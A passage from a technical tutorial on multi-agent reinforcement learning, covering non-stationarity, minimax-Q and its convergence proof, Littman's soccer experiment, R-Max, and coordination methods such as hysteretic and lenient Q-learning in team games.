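where a₋ᵢ is a combination of the other agents' actions and π_j is the policy of agent j. Its average reward depends on the other policies in the same way. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, the rules of the game never change here, only the policies do. While the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary MDP with its own Q*, and the theorem applies. When one of them changes its policy, agent i faces a different MDP, usually with a different Q*. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

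The game of matching pennies shows how far the target can move. Two players each show one side of a coin. The row player, the matcher, wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If the other player shows heads with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 for heads and 1 − 2q for tails. As q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the correct value of heads falls from 0.8 to −0.8, and tails becomes the better action.

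Since the game has only one state, the matcher can ignore the future and use the simpler update Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]. Suppose its learning rate is 1/n on the nth try of an action, which meets the conditions of the theorem. After 1,000 tries of heads against q = 0.9, its entry for heads is about 0.8. If the other player then switches to q = 0.1, the entry takes another 1,000 tries to fall to 0. With a constant rate of 0.1, it would take about seven, but the entry would keep fluctuating even if the other player never changed. Shrinking learning rates help a lone agent average out noise, but they slow an agent's response to changes in another agent's behavior.

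The other player also reacts. It wins when the coins differ, so once the matcher moves to tails, heads becomes the better choice for it and q rises again. Each agent's learning changes the problem the other has to solve.

The convergence proofs fail because Q* can change as the other agents learn. For any fixed policies of the other agents, the Bellman mapping is still a contraction, so at every moment the agent's average targets pull its table towards the current Q*. But Tsitsiklis's proof relies on the distance to a single Q* shrinking round after round, which isn't guaranteed if Q* changes between rounds. A lone agent's targets also change, because they contain its own estimates, but they settle as its table does.

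Littman called the MDP view of the world "solipsistic" because it can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) noted that ordinary Q-learning can still succeed if every agent's policy eventually stops changing, but its convergence theorem gives no reason to expect that to happen.

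Other learning methods have the same difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2022 simulation in which a planner and simulated workers both used policy-gradient methods, the planner to learn tax rates and the workers to learn how to respond to them. Training was unstable because each side kept changing the other's problem. To reduce this instability, the designers let the workers adapt to random taxes before the planner began to learn, and kept the planner's choices varied.

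### When the best policy is random

As in rock-paper-scissors, the players of matching pennies have to randomise, and the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. At this equilibrium, heads and tails are both worth 0 to the matcher, so it cannot work out from even an accurate Q-table how often to play each.

Boltzmann exploration would give equal Q-values equal probabilities, which is right here only by coincidence. Suppose the other player has to pay the matcher 3 instead of 1 when both show heads. In the only equilibrium of the new game, both players show heads one third of the time. Heads and tails are then both worth 1/3 to the matcher, so a Boltzmann agent with these Q-values would show heads half the time at any temperature. The other player could then always show tails, which would reduce the matcher's average payoff from 1/3 to 0.

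Littman saw this weakness in a small soccer game. Players trained by Q-learning beat a random opponent in more than 99% of games, but won none against challengers trained to beat them, because every deterministic attack in that game has a perfect defence. He also warned that two Q-learners training against each other are prone to "locking up", where both stop improving too early, though he acknowledged that other researchers had reported great success with such training.

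### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier distinguished two ways of using Q-learning among other agents. An independent learner runs single-agent Q-learning on its own actions and rewards and ignores everyone else. A joint-action learner keeps a Q-value for every combination of everyone's actions. With n agents and m actions each, they compare as follows:

| | Independent learner | Joint-action learner |
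|---|---|---|
| Entries per state | m | mⁿ |
| Has to observe | The state, its own action and its own reward | The same, plus every other agent's action |
| Also needs | Nothing | A way to predict what the others will do |

In matching pennies, an independent matcher has two entries, whose correct values change with q. A joint-action matcher has four entries, whose correct values stay fixed at 1 or −1 however the other player behaves. But the matcher cannot work out what to play from these four values alone.

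Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner therefore counts how often each other agent has chosen each action, and treats these frequencies as probabilities P̂. This way of forming beliefs comes from fictitious play, a procedure that George Brown proposed in 1951. The learner then computes the expected value of each of its own actions:

EV(a_i) = Σ_a₋ᵢ Q(a_i, a₋ᵢ) Π_{j≠i} P̂(a_j)

If the other player has shown heads in 90 of 100 rounds, heads is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is about the Q-value an independent learner would have for it. If the other player now shows tails every time, the joint-action learner needs 80 more rounds before it considers the two sides equally likely. The non-stationarity now affects its beliefs instead of its Q-values. Claus and Boutilier also noticed this slowness, and in their first experiments, basing the beliefs only on recent rounds helped.

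Joint tables also grow quickly with the number of agents. In a foraging game that Albrecht and colleagues use as an example, each agent has six actions, so three agents have 6³ = 216 joint actions and ten would have about 60 million.

Albrecht and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with central Q-learning, in which a single learner chooses the actions of all the agents. Central learning removes the non-stationarity, but it has to combine everyone's rewards into one number and communicate with every agent. They tested both methods on an 11-by-11 grid with two agents and two items, one of which the agents could only collect together. Averaged over 50 runs, the independent learners learned the task faster, because each had to explore 6 actions per state while the central learner had to explore 36. Both methods eventually found the optimal joint policy, which takes 13 steps. Independent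 learners have no general guarantee, but Albrecht and colleagues report that these learners can often compete with the best multi-agent methods.

They are also easy to add to an existing model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2024 simulation of an economy with 100 firms making consumer goods, some of which set their prices and output by tabular Q-learning. Each of these firms observed only how its price and stock compared with the market averages. When the firms had separate tables, they split into groups that followed different strategies.

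### Tan's hunters

Tan (1993) ran an early test of independent Q-learners in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*. Hunters chased randomly moving prey on a grid, and every agent could move up, down, left or right. Each hunter saw only part of the grid, and its state was the relative position of the nearest prey in view. It received a reward for a capture and a penalty for every other move, and it chose its moves by Boltzmann exploration. Each trial ended with the first capture, and Tan measured the average number of steps this took. After training, independent hunters caught prey in far fewer steps than hunters that moved at random. Tan also tested whether cooperation would improve on this.

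Tan first let agents share what they saw. A hunter caught its prey in fewer steps when a scout wandered at random and reported any prey in view. The benefit grew with the scout's range of vision. But when two hunters scouted for each other, sharing slowed their training if both could see only a short distance, because neither could keep a prey in view long enough for the other to learn to catch up. With better vision, hunters that scouted for each other needed fewer steps than independent hunters, even after learning had settled.

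In the next experiments, either hunter could catch a prey alone, and the hunters shared what they had learned. Some pairs used a single policy that both updated. Others averaged their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps, and still others replayed the moves that had led to each other's captures. All these pairs learned faster than independent hunters, but the independent hunters eventually did just as well.

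However, the independent hunters did significantly worse in the long run when a capture required two hunters in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, each hunter learned to run straight at a prey. If both chased the same one, they caught it, and otherwise both received the penalty. Their performance kept fluctuating over 10,000 trials. A hunter could not tell whether its partner was nearby, so its Q-value for approaching a prey averaged over both situations, with weights that depended on the partner's current policy.

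Tan then let each hunter see its partner as well. This made the table much larger. For example, a hunter that sees two cells in every direction has 26 possible states if it tracks only the nearest prey (25 positions and "none in view"), but 26 × 26 = 676 if it also tracks a partner. These hunters started more slowly than the independent ones but soon overtook them. Hunters that also shared what they saw started even more slowly but ended up best. The final ranking was the same with only one prey, when the hunters could not choose different targets. Tan took this as a sign that hunters who could see each other had learned to herd the prey.

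Even the hunters that saw their partners were independent learners by Claus and Boutilier's definition, because they kept Q-values only for their own moves. They improved because they had a better description of the state, even though their partners were still learning. Much of the difficulty for the hunters that couldn't see their partners therefore probably came from that missing information rather than from the partners' changing policies.

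### Replacing the max

Much of the later theory starts from joint-action tables, an approach that Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) call the "Bellman heritage" in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*. They give two reasons why independent Q-learning is poorly motivated. Its Q-values leave out the other agents' actions, and the largest Q-value is no longer a sensible estimate of the next state's value, because the agent does not control what the others will do there.

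The methods in this line correct the first fault by indexing the table by joint actions:

Q_i(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + α [ r_i + γ V_i(s') ]

To correct the second, they replace the max by setting V_i(s') to what agent i gets under some solution of a one-shot game, called the stage game. The payoffs of this game are the Q-values of the joint actions in s'.

The choice of solution can make a large difference. Suppose two agents' Q-values in s' form the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

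| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The next table gives the value V₁(s') that each method would use for agent 1, the row player. The independent learner has no joint table, so its value assumes it has learned accurate Q-values against a driver who swerves half the time. In the fourth row, agent 1 believes that the other driver swerves half the time.

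| Method | V₁(s') | In Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | max_a₁ Q₁(s', a₁) | 4 |
| Friend-Q | max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s', a₁, a₂) | 7 |
| Minimax-Q | max_p min_a₂ Σ_a₁ p(a₁) Q₁(s', a₁, a₂) | 2 |
| Best response to beliefs | max_a₁ Σ_a₂ P̂(a₂) Q₁(s', a₁, a₂) | 4 |
| Nash-Q | Agent 1's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game | 2, 4.67 or 7 |
| Correlated Q-learning | Agent 1's payoff in a correlated equilibrium of the stage game | 5.25, for example |

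Friend-Q assumes that the other driver will do whatever is best for agent 1. Minimax-Q, which Littman designed for two-player zero-sum games, assumes that the other driver will do whatever is worst for agent 1. Here p is the mixed strategy that agent 1 would use to protect itself. With r = 0 and γ = 0.9, the target for the same step would be 6.3 under Friend-Q and 1.8 under minimax-Q.

In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. In Chicken, the signal could recommend that both drivers swerve half the time, that only the first swerve a quarter of the time, and that only the second swerve the remaining quarter. Each driver gets 6 when both swerve, 2 when only that driver swerves, and 7 when only the other does, for an average of 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.25. To compute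 a Nash or correlated equilibrium, an agent needs everyone's Q-values, so it normally has to observe the other agents' rewards as well as their actions.

With only one agent, every rule in the table reduces to the ordinary max, so all these methods generalise Q-learning. Albrecht and colleagues still present minimax, Nash and correlated Q-learning as versions of one algorithm in their 2024 textbook.

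The average reward and transition probabilities for a joint action stay fixed even while all the agents are learning. If V_i also depends only on the Q-values, as in minimax-Q, the agent again has a fixed equation to solve, whatever the others do. If V_i depends on beliefs about the other agents, it still changes whenever those beliefs do. In a game like Chicken, which has three equilibria, Nash-Q has no single equation until someone chooses which equilibrium to use.

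## Why does the guarantee survive in two-player zero-sum games?

When other agents keep learning, the value of a state to one agent usually keeps changing. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because each state has a single value that the agent can guarantee itself no matter what its opponent does. Minimax-Q learns these values, and the convergence argument for ordinary Q-learning covers it with only a small change.

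### Shapley's theorem

Take a zero-sum matrix game and write M(a, o) for the agent's payoff when it plays a and its opponent plays o. If the agent picks its actions with probabilities p, the worst it can expect is the smallest average payoff over the opponent's actions. The best p makes this worst case as good as possible:

val(M) = max_p min_o Σ_a p(a) M(a, o)

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the opponent can also randomise in a way that holds the agent to exactly this amount. Here is an example, showing the agent's payoffs:

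| | Opponent: Left | Opponent: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: Left** | 2 | 8 |
| **Agent: Right** | 6 | 4 |

Always playing Left guarantees the agent only 2, and always playing Right guarantees 4. If the agent plays Left a quarter of the time, it averages 5 against either of the opponent's actions. The opponent can hold the agent to 5 by playing each of its own actions half the time, so the game is worth 5. Chicken has no such value, because its three equilibria give a driver different payoffs.

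Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) extended this idea to games that move between states. In his model, every step has some chance of ending the game, whatever the players do. Such a game ends after finitely many steps with probability 1, which keeps the expected payoffs finite (*Stochastic game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). A discount factor also keeps them finite.

Shapley proved that every state of such a game has a value, and that both players have optimal policies that are stationary. In the discounted version, the values satisfy

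V*(s) = val[ R(s, a, o) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a, o) V*(s') ]

The expression in brackets is a matrix with one entry for each pair of actions, so the players can treat each state as a matrix game whose payoffs include future rewards. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game.

### Minimax-Q

Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019) that he came to the subject through "sumo", a video game designed by his mentor David Ackley. He wanted to apply reinforcement learning to the game but realised that Q-learning could not produce the random behaviour a good player would need.

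His minimax-Q algorithm solves Shapley's equation from samples, just as Q-learning solves Bellman's. The agent keeps an entry Q(s, a, o) for every state and pair of actions. To find V(s), it solves a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) and the guaranteed payoff v:

- maximise v
- subject to Σ_a p(a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every opponent action o
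- with every p(a) at least 0 and Σ_a p(a) = 1.

The solution gives the agent both the value of the state and a policy for it, so the agent does not have to guess from the Q-values how often to play each action. In Littman's paper the full loop is as follows:

```
for every state s, agent action a and opponent action o:
    Q(s, a, o) ← 1;  V(s) ← 1;  π(a | s) ← 1 / (number of actions)
α ← 1
observe the current state s
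repeat:
    with probability ε pick a at random; otherwise draw a from π(· | s)
    take a; observe the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s'
    Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s') ]
    solve the linear program for s
    π(· | s) ← the best p;  V(s) ← the best v
    α ← α · decay
    s ← s'
```

Suppose the matrix above holds the Q-values for s', so V(s') = 5, and the Q-values for s are these:

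| | Opponent: Left | Opponent: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: Left** | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Agent: Right** | 1 | 3 |

The linear program for s gives a value of 1.67, and the agent plays Left 44% of the time. Both players then choose Left, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the game moves to s'. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the entry rises from 2.5 to 4. Under Friend-Q, the target would have been 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

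With the new entry, the value of s rises to 2. The agent now plays Left only 33% of the time, although Left has become more rewarding. It needs less Left to protect itself against an opponent who plays Left, so it can play Right more often to protect itself against an opponent who plays Right.

Solving a linear program after every step takes a lot of computation. Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be enough, since each program differs only slightly from the last one for the same state. Games with alternating turns, such as checkers, do not need linear programs, because the value of a position is the largest or smallest Q-value there, depending on whose turn it is.

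### Why the operator is still a contraction

The proof for ordinary Q-learning uses only one fact about the max, which is that changing every entry by at most d changes the maximum by at most d. The minimax value has the same property. Suppose no entry of M₁ differs from the matching entry of M₂ by more than d. For fixed p and o, the average payoffs then differ by at most d, because the probabilities add up to 1. The worst case for each p therefore changes by at most d, and so does the best of these worst cases:

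|val(M₁) − val(M₂)| ≤ max_{a,o} |M₁(a, o) − M₂(a, o)|

In the example above, one entry rose by 1.5 but the value of the state rose by only 0.33.

Now write Q(s') for the matrix of Q-values in s' and define

(HQ)(s, a, o) = R(s, a, o) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a, o) val(Q(s'))

The rewards cancel when we compare two tables, and the inequality for val leaves

‖HQ₁ − HQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

So H is a contraction with a single fixed point Q*. Game theorists usually apply the same step to V instead of Q, and Sorin calls that version the Shapley operator in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. Value iteration had a convergence proof for these games in 1953, before Bellman introduced MDPs in 1957, but Littman learned of it only after 1994.

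The val is also inside the average over next states, like the max in Q-learning, so a target based on the one next state the agent observes is correct on average. The opponent's policy does not appear in H, so an opponent that learns can change only which entries the agent updates and how often. Tsitsiklis had already shown that updating entries unevenly does not prevent convergence, as long as every entry keeps being updated.

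That condition is harder to meet than with one agent, because every pair of actions has to occur infinitely often in every state, and the agent cannot make its opponent explore.

If the condition holds, the agent learns a policy that guarantees at least V*(s) against any opponent. Shoham and colleagues point out that when two minimax-Q agents train together, convergence to the correct Q-values also means convergence to a Nash equilibrium. However, the policy does not exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax policy averages 0 even against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would average 1.

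### The general theorem

Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, "although it sure seemed like it should". The proof came two years later in joint work with Csaba Szepesvári. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, replaced the two operations in the Bellman equation, the max over actions and the average over next states, with general operators. They required each operator to be a non-expansion, meaning that it never magnifies the largest difference between two sets of numbers. With γ below 1, the equation then has exactly one solution. It covers several known models:

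| Model | Over actions | Over next states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | max | average |
| Evaluating a fixed policy | average under the policy | average |
| Zero-sum game with alternating turns | max or min, depending on who moves | average |
| Zero-sum game with simultaneous moves | minimax value | average |
| Risk-sensitive MDP | max | worst possible next state |
| Agent that must keep exploring | max over the permitted policies | average |

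The last model, from George John, suits an agent that must act at random some of the time, for example 5%. The agent learns the best policy under that restriction, so on the cliff grid it would account for its own random moves when choosing a path.

Their convergence theorem separates two uses of the table in each update. The agent blends the new target with the old entry, and it also uses the table to compute the target. Suppose for a moment that targets used the correct values V* instead of current estimates. The agent would then only be averaging noisy samples with a fixed mean, and the classical result of Robbins and Monro would apply. The theorem gives conditions under which the real process has the same limit. For each entry x and step t, let G_t(x) bound how strongly the new entry depends on the old table, and let F_t(x) bound how strongly it depends on errors in the values used for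 the target. The conditions are:

1. With targets based on V*, two different old tables lead to new entries that differ by at most G_t(x) times the largest difference between the tables.
2. Replacing V* in the target by another estimate V changes the new entry by at most F_t(x) times the largest error in V.
3. The product of the G_t(x) from any step onwards goes to zero, uniformly over the entries, so the starting guess fades.
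4. There is a number γ below 1 such that F_t(x) ≤ γ(1 − G_t(x)) for all large t.

For the entry that minimax-Q updates, G is 1 − α and F is γα, so the fourth condition holds exactly. If the learning rates satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions and the rewards have finite variance, the third condition holds and the averaging converges, so Q converges to Q* with probability 1.

Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, present the same approach as a way to simplify convergence proofs. To prove that a learner converges when it updates entries one at a time, it is enough to prove that a simpler version converges when it updates all of them together. Their examples include model-based learning and a form of Q-learning that updates several states at once.

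Max, min, mean, median and fixed weighted averages are all non-expansions, but the mode (the most common value) is not. Changing 0, 0, 10 and 10.1 to 0, 0.1, 10 and 10 moves no number by more than 0.1, yet the mode changes from 0 to 10.

An average with Boltzmann weights also fails, because it can enlarge a difference between values. At T = 1, the Boltzmann average of 0 and 2 is 1.76, and that of 0 and 3 is 2.86, so raising one entry by 1 raises the average by about 1.10. When γ is above 0.92, the increase is still more than 1 after discounting. The theorem therefore does not cover Expected Sarsa with Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature, although such an agent may still converge. The smooth maximum in soft Q-learning does not enlarge differences, because its slopes with respect to the entries are probabilities that add up to 1.

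### The soccer experiment

Littman's soccer game is played on a 4-by-5 grid. Two players, A and B, occupy different squares, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and their moves take effect in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player already there. A goal is worth one point. After a goal, both players return to their starting squares and one of them, chosen at random, gets the ball. The discount factor is 0.9.

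The game has 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. With 25 pairs of actions in each state, minimax-Q needs 19,000 entries, while ordinary Q-learning needs 3,800. A defender can block an attacker by standing where the attacker wants to go. In one position, the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

Littman trained four policies for one million steps each. He trained one minimax-Q learner and one Q-learner against an opponent that moved at random, and one of each against a copy of the same learner with its own table. All of them explored on 20% of steps, and their learning rate fell from 1 to 0.01. He then froze the policies and tested them against three opponents:

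- The random player.
- A hand-built player with simple fixed rules for scoring and blocking, which won 99.5% of its own games against the random player.
- A challenger, which Littman trained by Q-learning to beat that particular policy.

To imitate discounting, he ended the game in a draw with probability 0.1 at each step. The table gives the share of completed games that each policy won:

| Learner | Training opponent | vs random | vs hand-built | vs challenger |
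|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The results against the challengers support the case for minimax-Q, since the minimax policies won more than a third of their games while the Q-learning policies never scored. But the game is fair, so an optimal policy would break even against any challenger. Littman called the policy trained against another minimax-Q learner "beatable but only barely so", but that description is generous because the policy won only three games in eight.

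Littman concluded that the minimax-Q learners had not finished converging. The training opponent should not affect the result in the limit, but it matters before then because a strong opponent brings the learner into important positions more often. The learning rate may also have contributed. Littman multiplied it by 0.9999954 after every step, so the rates would have had a finite sum even with endless training, and the convergence theorem would not have applied. Over the million steps, the rates add up to about 215,000, an average of about 11 per Q-table entry, and entries for rare positions would have received much less.

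Ordinary Q-learning in self-play has no convergence guarantee in this game, yet it produced the policy that did best against the hand-built player, with 76.3%. Littman attributed the gap between the two Q-learning policies to luck. The one trained in self-play had happened to find a perfect defence against this opponent, and a slightly different opponent might have reversed the ranking.

That explanation is plausible, but with only one trained policy of each kind, the experiment cannot show how often Q-learning would be so lucky. The result also does not contradict Shapley's theorem, because a minimax policy protects the agent against its worst opponent and may win less than another policy against a particular opponent. The Q-learner trained against the random player shows a similar trade-off. It completed 11,300 games against that player in 100,000 steps, compared with 6,500 for the minimax-Q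 learner with the same training, but then lost nearly three quarters of its games to the hand-built player.

### Should the agent stop learning?

Littman's retrospective describes an objection to freezing the policies before the tests. An agent that keeps learning may not need a random policy, because it can adjust if it plays one action too often and an opponent takes advantage. Littman accepts that separating training from testing is awkward, but replies that it is reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce a good fixed policy, as is standard in supervised learning and single-agent reinforcement learning.

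He had already given another answer in 1994. An opponent can lead an adaptive agent into learning a poor policy and then exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent could play rock until the agent learns to play paper, then switch to scissors.

He considers another flaw in his setup more important. The opponent strongly influences what the agent can learn during training, and in a zero-sum game it has no reason to help. It may keep the agent in a small part of the game, so that the agent plays very badly when a test reaches other parts.

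This is one reason why Littman prefers the guarantees of R-Max, an algorithm that measures success over the agent's whole life. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, designed it for two-player zero-sum games, although researchers now mostly use it in MDPs. Like minimax-Q, it requires the agent to see the opponent's actions. Unlike minimax-Q, it builds a model of the game:

1. At first, the model assumes that every pair of actions pays R_max, the highest possible reward, and leads to an imaginary state that pays R_max for ever.
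2. The agent computes the policy with the best worst-case average reward over the next T steps of the model, and follows it.
3. After each step it records the reward and the next state. Once a pair of actions has enough samples in some state, the agent marks it as known and puts the observed frequencies into the model.
4. It then computes a new policy and continues.

Here T is the mixing time of an optimal policy, the number of steps after which its average reward is guaranteed to be within ε of its long-run value. If the agent does not know T, it can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

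To stop the agent from learning, an opponent has to keep it among the known pairs of actions. But the model is accurate there, so the agent earns the high average reward its model predicts. Brafman and Tennenholtz make this precise for a model whose known parts are exact. For any α between 0 and 1, either the agent's average reward over the next T steps is within α of the best it could guarantee, or it tries an unknown pair with probability at least α/R_max. The agent can't tell in advance which will happen, because that depends on the opponent.

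The agent has only finitely many pairs to learn, so unprofitable exploration must eventually end. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best average that any policy with mixing time at most T can guarantee. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The 1996 theorem for minimax-Q does not bound the number of steps.

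A polynomial sample bound can still be very large. With N states, the sample threshold in the proof is at least (4NT·R_max/ε)³ for each pair of actions in each state. For a game with soccer's 760 states, rewards of at most 1, T = 50 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸. Later methods need far fewer samples if a simulator is available. *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2019) extends a variance-reduced form of Q-learning to games with alternating turns. Up to logarithmic factors, the extended method needs no more samples per state-action pair than the best methods for MDPs.

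Littman also writes that R-Max "at least learns the target stochastic policy", but this is not always true. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that the opponent's choices may prevent the agent from ever learning some parts of the game. The agent may then settle on a policy that differs from the optimal one but still earns at least the optimal guarantee against this opponent. If someone froze that policy and tested it against a new opponent, as Littman did with his soccer players, the guarantee would no longer apply.

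## How can a team with one shared reward learn to coordinate?

When all agents share one reward, whatever is best for one of them is best for all. Friend-Q's assumption that the others will help is then justified, and the optimal values of joint actions satisfy a single equation:

Q*(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a₁, …, aₙ) max_{b₁, …, bₙ} Q*(s', b₁, …, bₙ)

This is the Bellman optimality equation of an MDP whose actions are joint actions. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026) point out in *Bridging MARL to SARL* that treating the team as one agent loses nothing if all its members see the full state. Ordinary Q-learning on the joint table therefore converges to Q* if the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often.

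Agents that know Q* can still fail to coordinate. In the earlier team game, two agents get 10 if they choose the same letter, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Even if both know the whole table, they may choose different letters, because matching on A and matching on B have the same value.

The joint table also grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) tested learning methods on a surface where 270 small actuators, each with five actions, push an object around. For each position of the object, independent learners need 1,350 Q-values in total, while a joint table would need about 5 × 10¹⁸⁸.

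### Three small games

Claus and Boutilier studied coordination in repeated games with a single state, beginning with the game of matching letters. If both agents always choose at random, an independent learner's two entries both approach 5, so it learns nothing useful. With Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature, if one agent happens to prefer A, A becomes the better choice for the other, and the preference grows. In 100 runs of 50 rounds each, the independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each letter in about half of the runs.

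Joint-action learners did only slightly better, although they could distinguish all four outcomes. Claus and Boutilier explain that these learners average over their beliefs, so they assign their own actions nearly the same values as independent learners do.

Their penalty game adds a cost k for a failed attempt to coordinate. Each cell shows the reward that both agents receive:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
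| **a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | k | 0 | 10 |

The best joint actions are (a, a) and (c, c), but b never risks the penalty k. Against a partner that explores uniformly at random, a and c are each worth (10 + 0 + k)/3 on average, and b is worth 2/3, so b looks best whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, a and c average −30 each. Both agents then move towards b, and once the partner plays b, b is the best reply. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents reached a best joint action less often as the penalty grew.

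The climbing game is harder:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, agent 1, which picks the row, sees these averages:

- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

The action needed for the best outcome has the worst average reward. If the partner splits its remaining choices evenly between b and c, agent 1 prefers a only when the partner plays a more than 61% of the time. The partner has a similar reason to wait for agent 1 to play a. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this problem relative overgeneralization.

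Claus and Boutilier's agents first settled on (c, c). Agent 1 then learned to play b, which gives a reward of 6 against c, and after a delay agent 2 also switched to b, raising the reward to 7. They stayed at (b, b). If one agent plays b and the other tries a, the team loses 30, so neither can move towards (a, a) alone.

Claus and Boutilier state a theorem about this behaviour and argue for it informally. For both kinds of learner, the probability that the agents are playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1 if the learning rates meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, the agents never stop trying any action, and their exploration rates fall to zero. Outside equilibrium, some agent eventually finds a better reply. Leaving an equilibrium usually takes several exploratory moves close together, and such runs become ever rarer. But (b, b) is an equilibrium in both games, so the theorem allows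 the agents to end up there.

The result also depends heavily on how fast exploration falls. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners on the penalty game with k = −100, starting from a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds. With a factor of 0.9, the agents never learned a best joint action. They learned one in 62% of runs with 0.99, in 97% with 0.997 and in only 73% with 0.998. With 0.998, the temperature was still about 12 at the end, so the agents were choosing largely at random. In the climbing game, even the best schedule Matignon and colleagues found worked in only 16% of runs.

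### Ignoring bad news

The averages are misleading because they include the partner's mistakes. An agent could instead judge each action by the best result it has produced, assuming the partner will learn to choose the matching action. In the climbing game, this gives 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, which ranks the actions correctly.

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, built an independent learner on this idea. Its entries start low and can only rise:

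Q_i(s, a_i) ← max { Q_i(s, a_i), r + γ max_b Q_i(s', b) }

If rewards and transitions are deterministic, each entry rises to the value of the best joint action that includes a_i. A second rule handles ties by having each agent keep its current action in a state until another action has a strictly higher Q-value. If the agents in the penalty game try (a, a) before (c, c), both entries for a rise to 10 and both agents adopt a. When they later try (c, c), the entries for c also rise to 10, but neither agent switches because the values are only equal. Matignon and colleagues report that Lauer and Riedmiller's method provably finds an optimal joint policy in every deterministic team Markov game, although each agent stores values only for its own actions.

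The method fails when rewards are random because the best result may be due to luck. In a partly random version of the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but the entry for b rises to 14 and stays there, above the 11 for a. Ordinary Q-learning also overestimates values, but it can lower an entry that is too high. An optimistic learner never lowers its entries, so it also fails if its starting values are too high.

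Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise. It computes the usual temporal-difference error δ, but uses a smaller learning rate when the error is negative:

Q_i(s, a_i) ← Q_i(s, a_i) + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q_i(s, a_i) + βδ if δ < 0, with β < α.

With β = α this is ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 the entries never fall. In between, an entry settles where the rare large pushes upwards balance the weakened pushes downwards. The table shows where agent 1's entries settle in the original climbing game against a random partner, if the learning rates are small:

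| Action | Q-learning | Hysteretic, β = α/10 | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| b | −5.67 | 4.76 | 7 |
| c | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5 |

The hysteretic learner ranks action a first. If (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0, the learner's entry for b settles at 6.13, only slightly below 6.67.

Wei and Luke tested these methods over 10,000 runs per game, after tuning the settings for each. They also tested their own version of lenient learning. A lenient agent starts out ignoring most bad results and ignores fewer of them as it gains experience with an action. In the fully random climbing game, every joint action has two equally likely payoffs, with the same averages as in the original. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a best joint action:

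| Method | Penalty, k = −10 | Climbing | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
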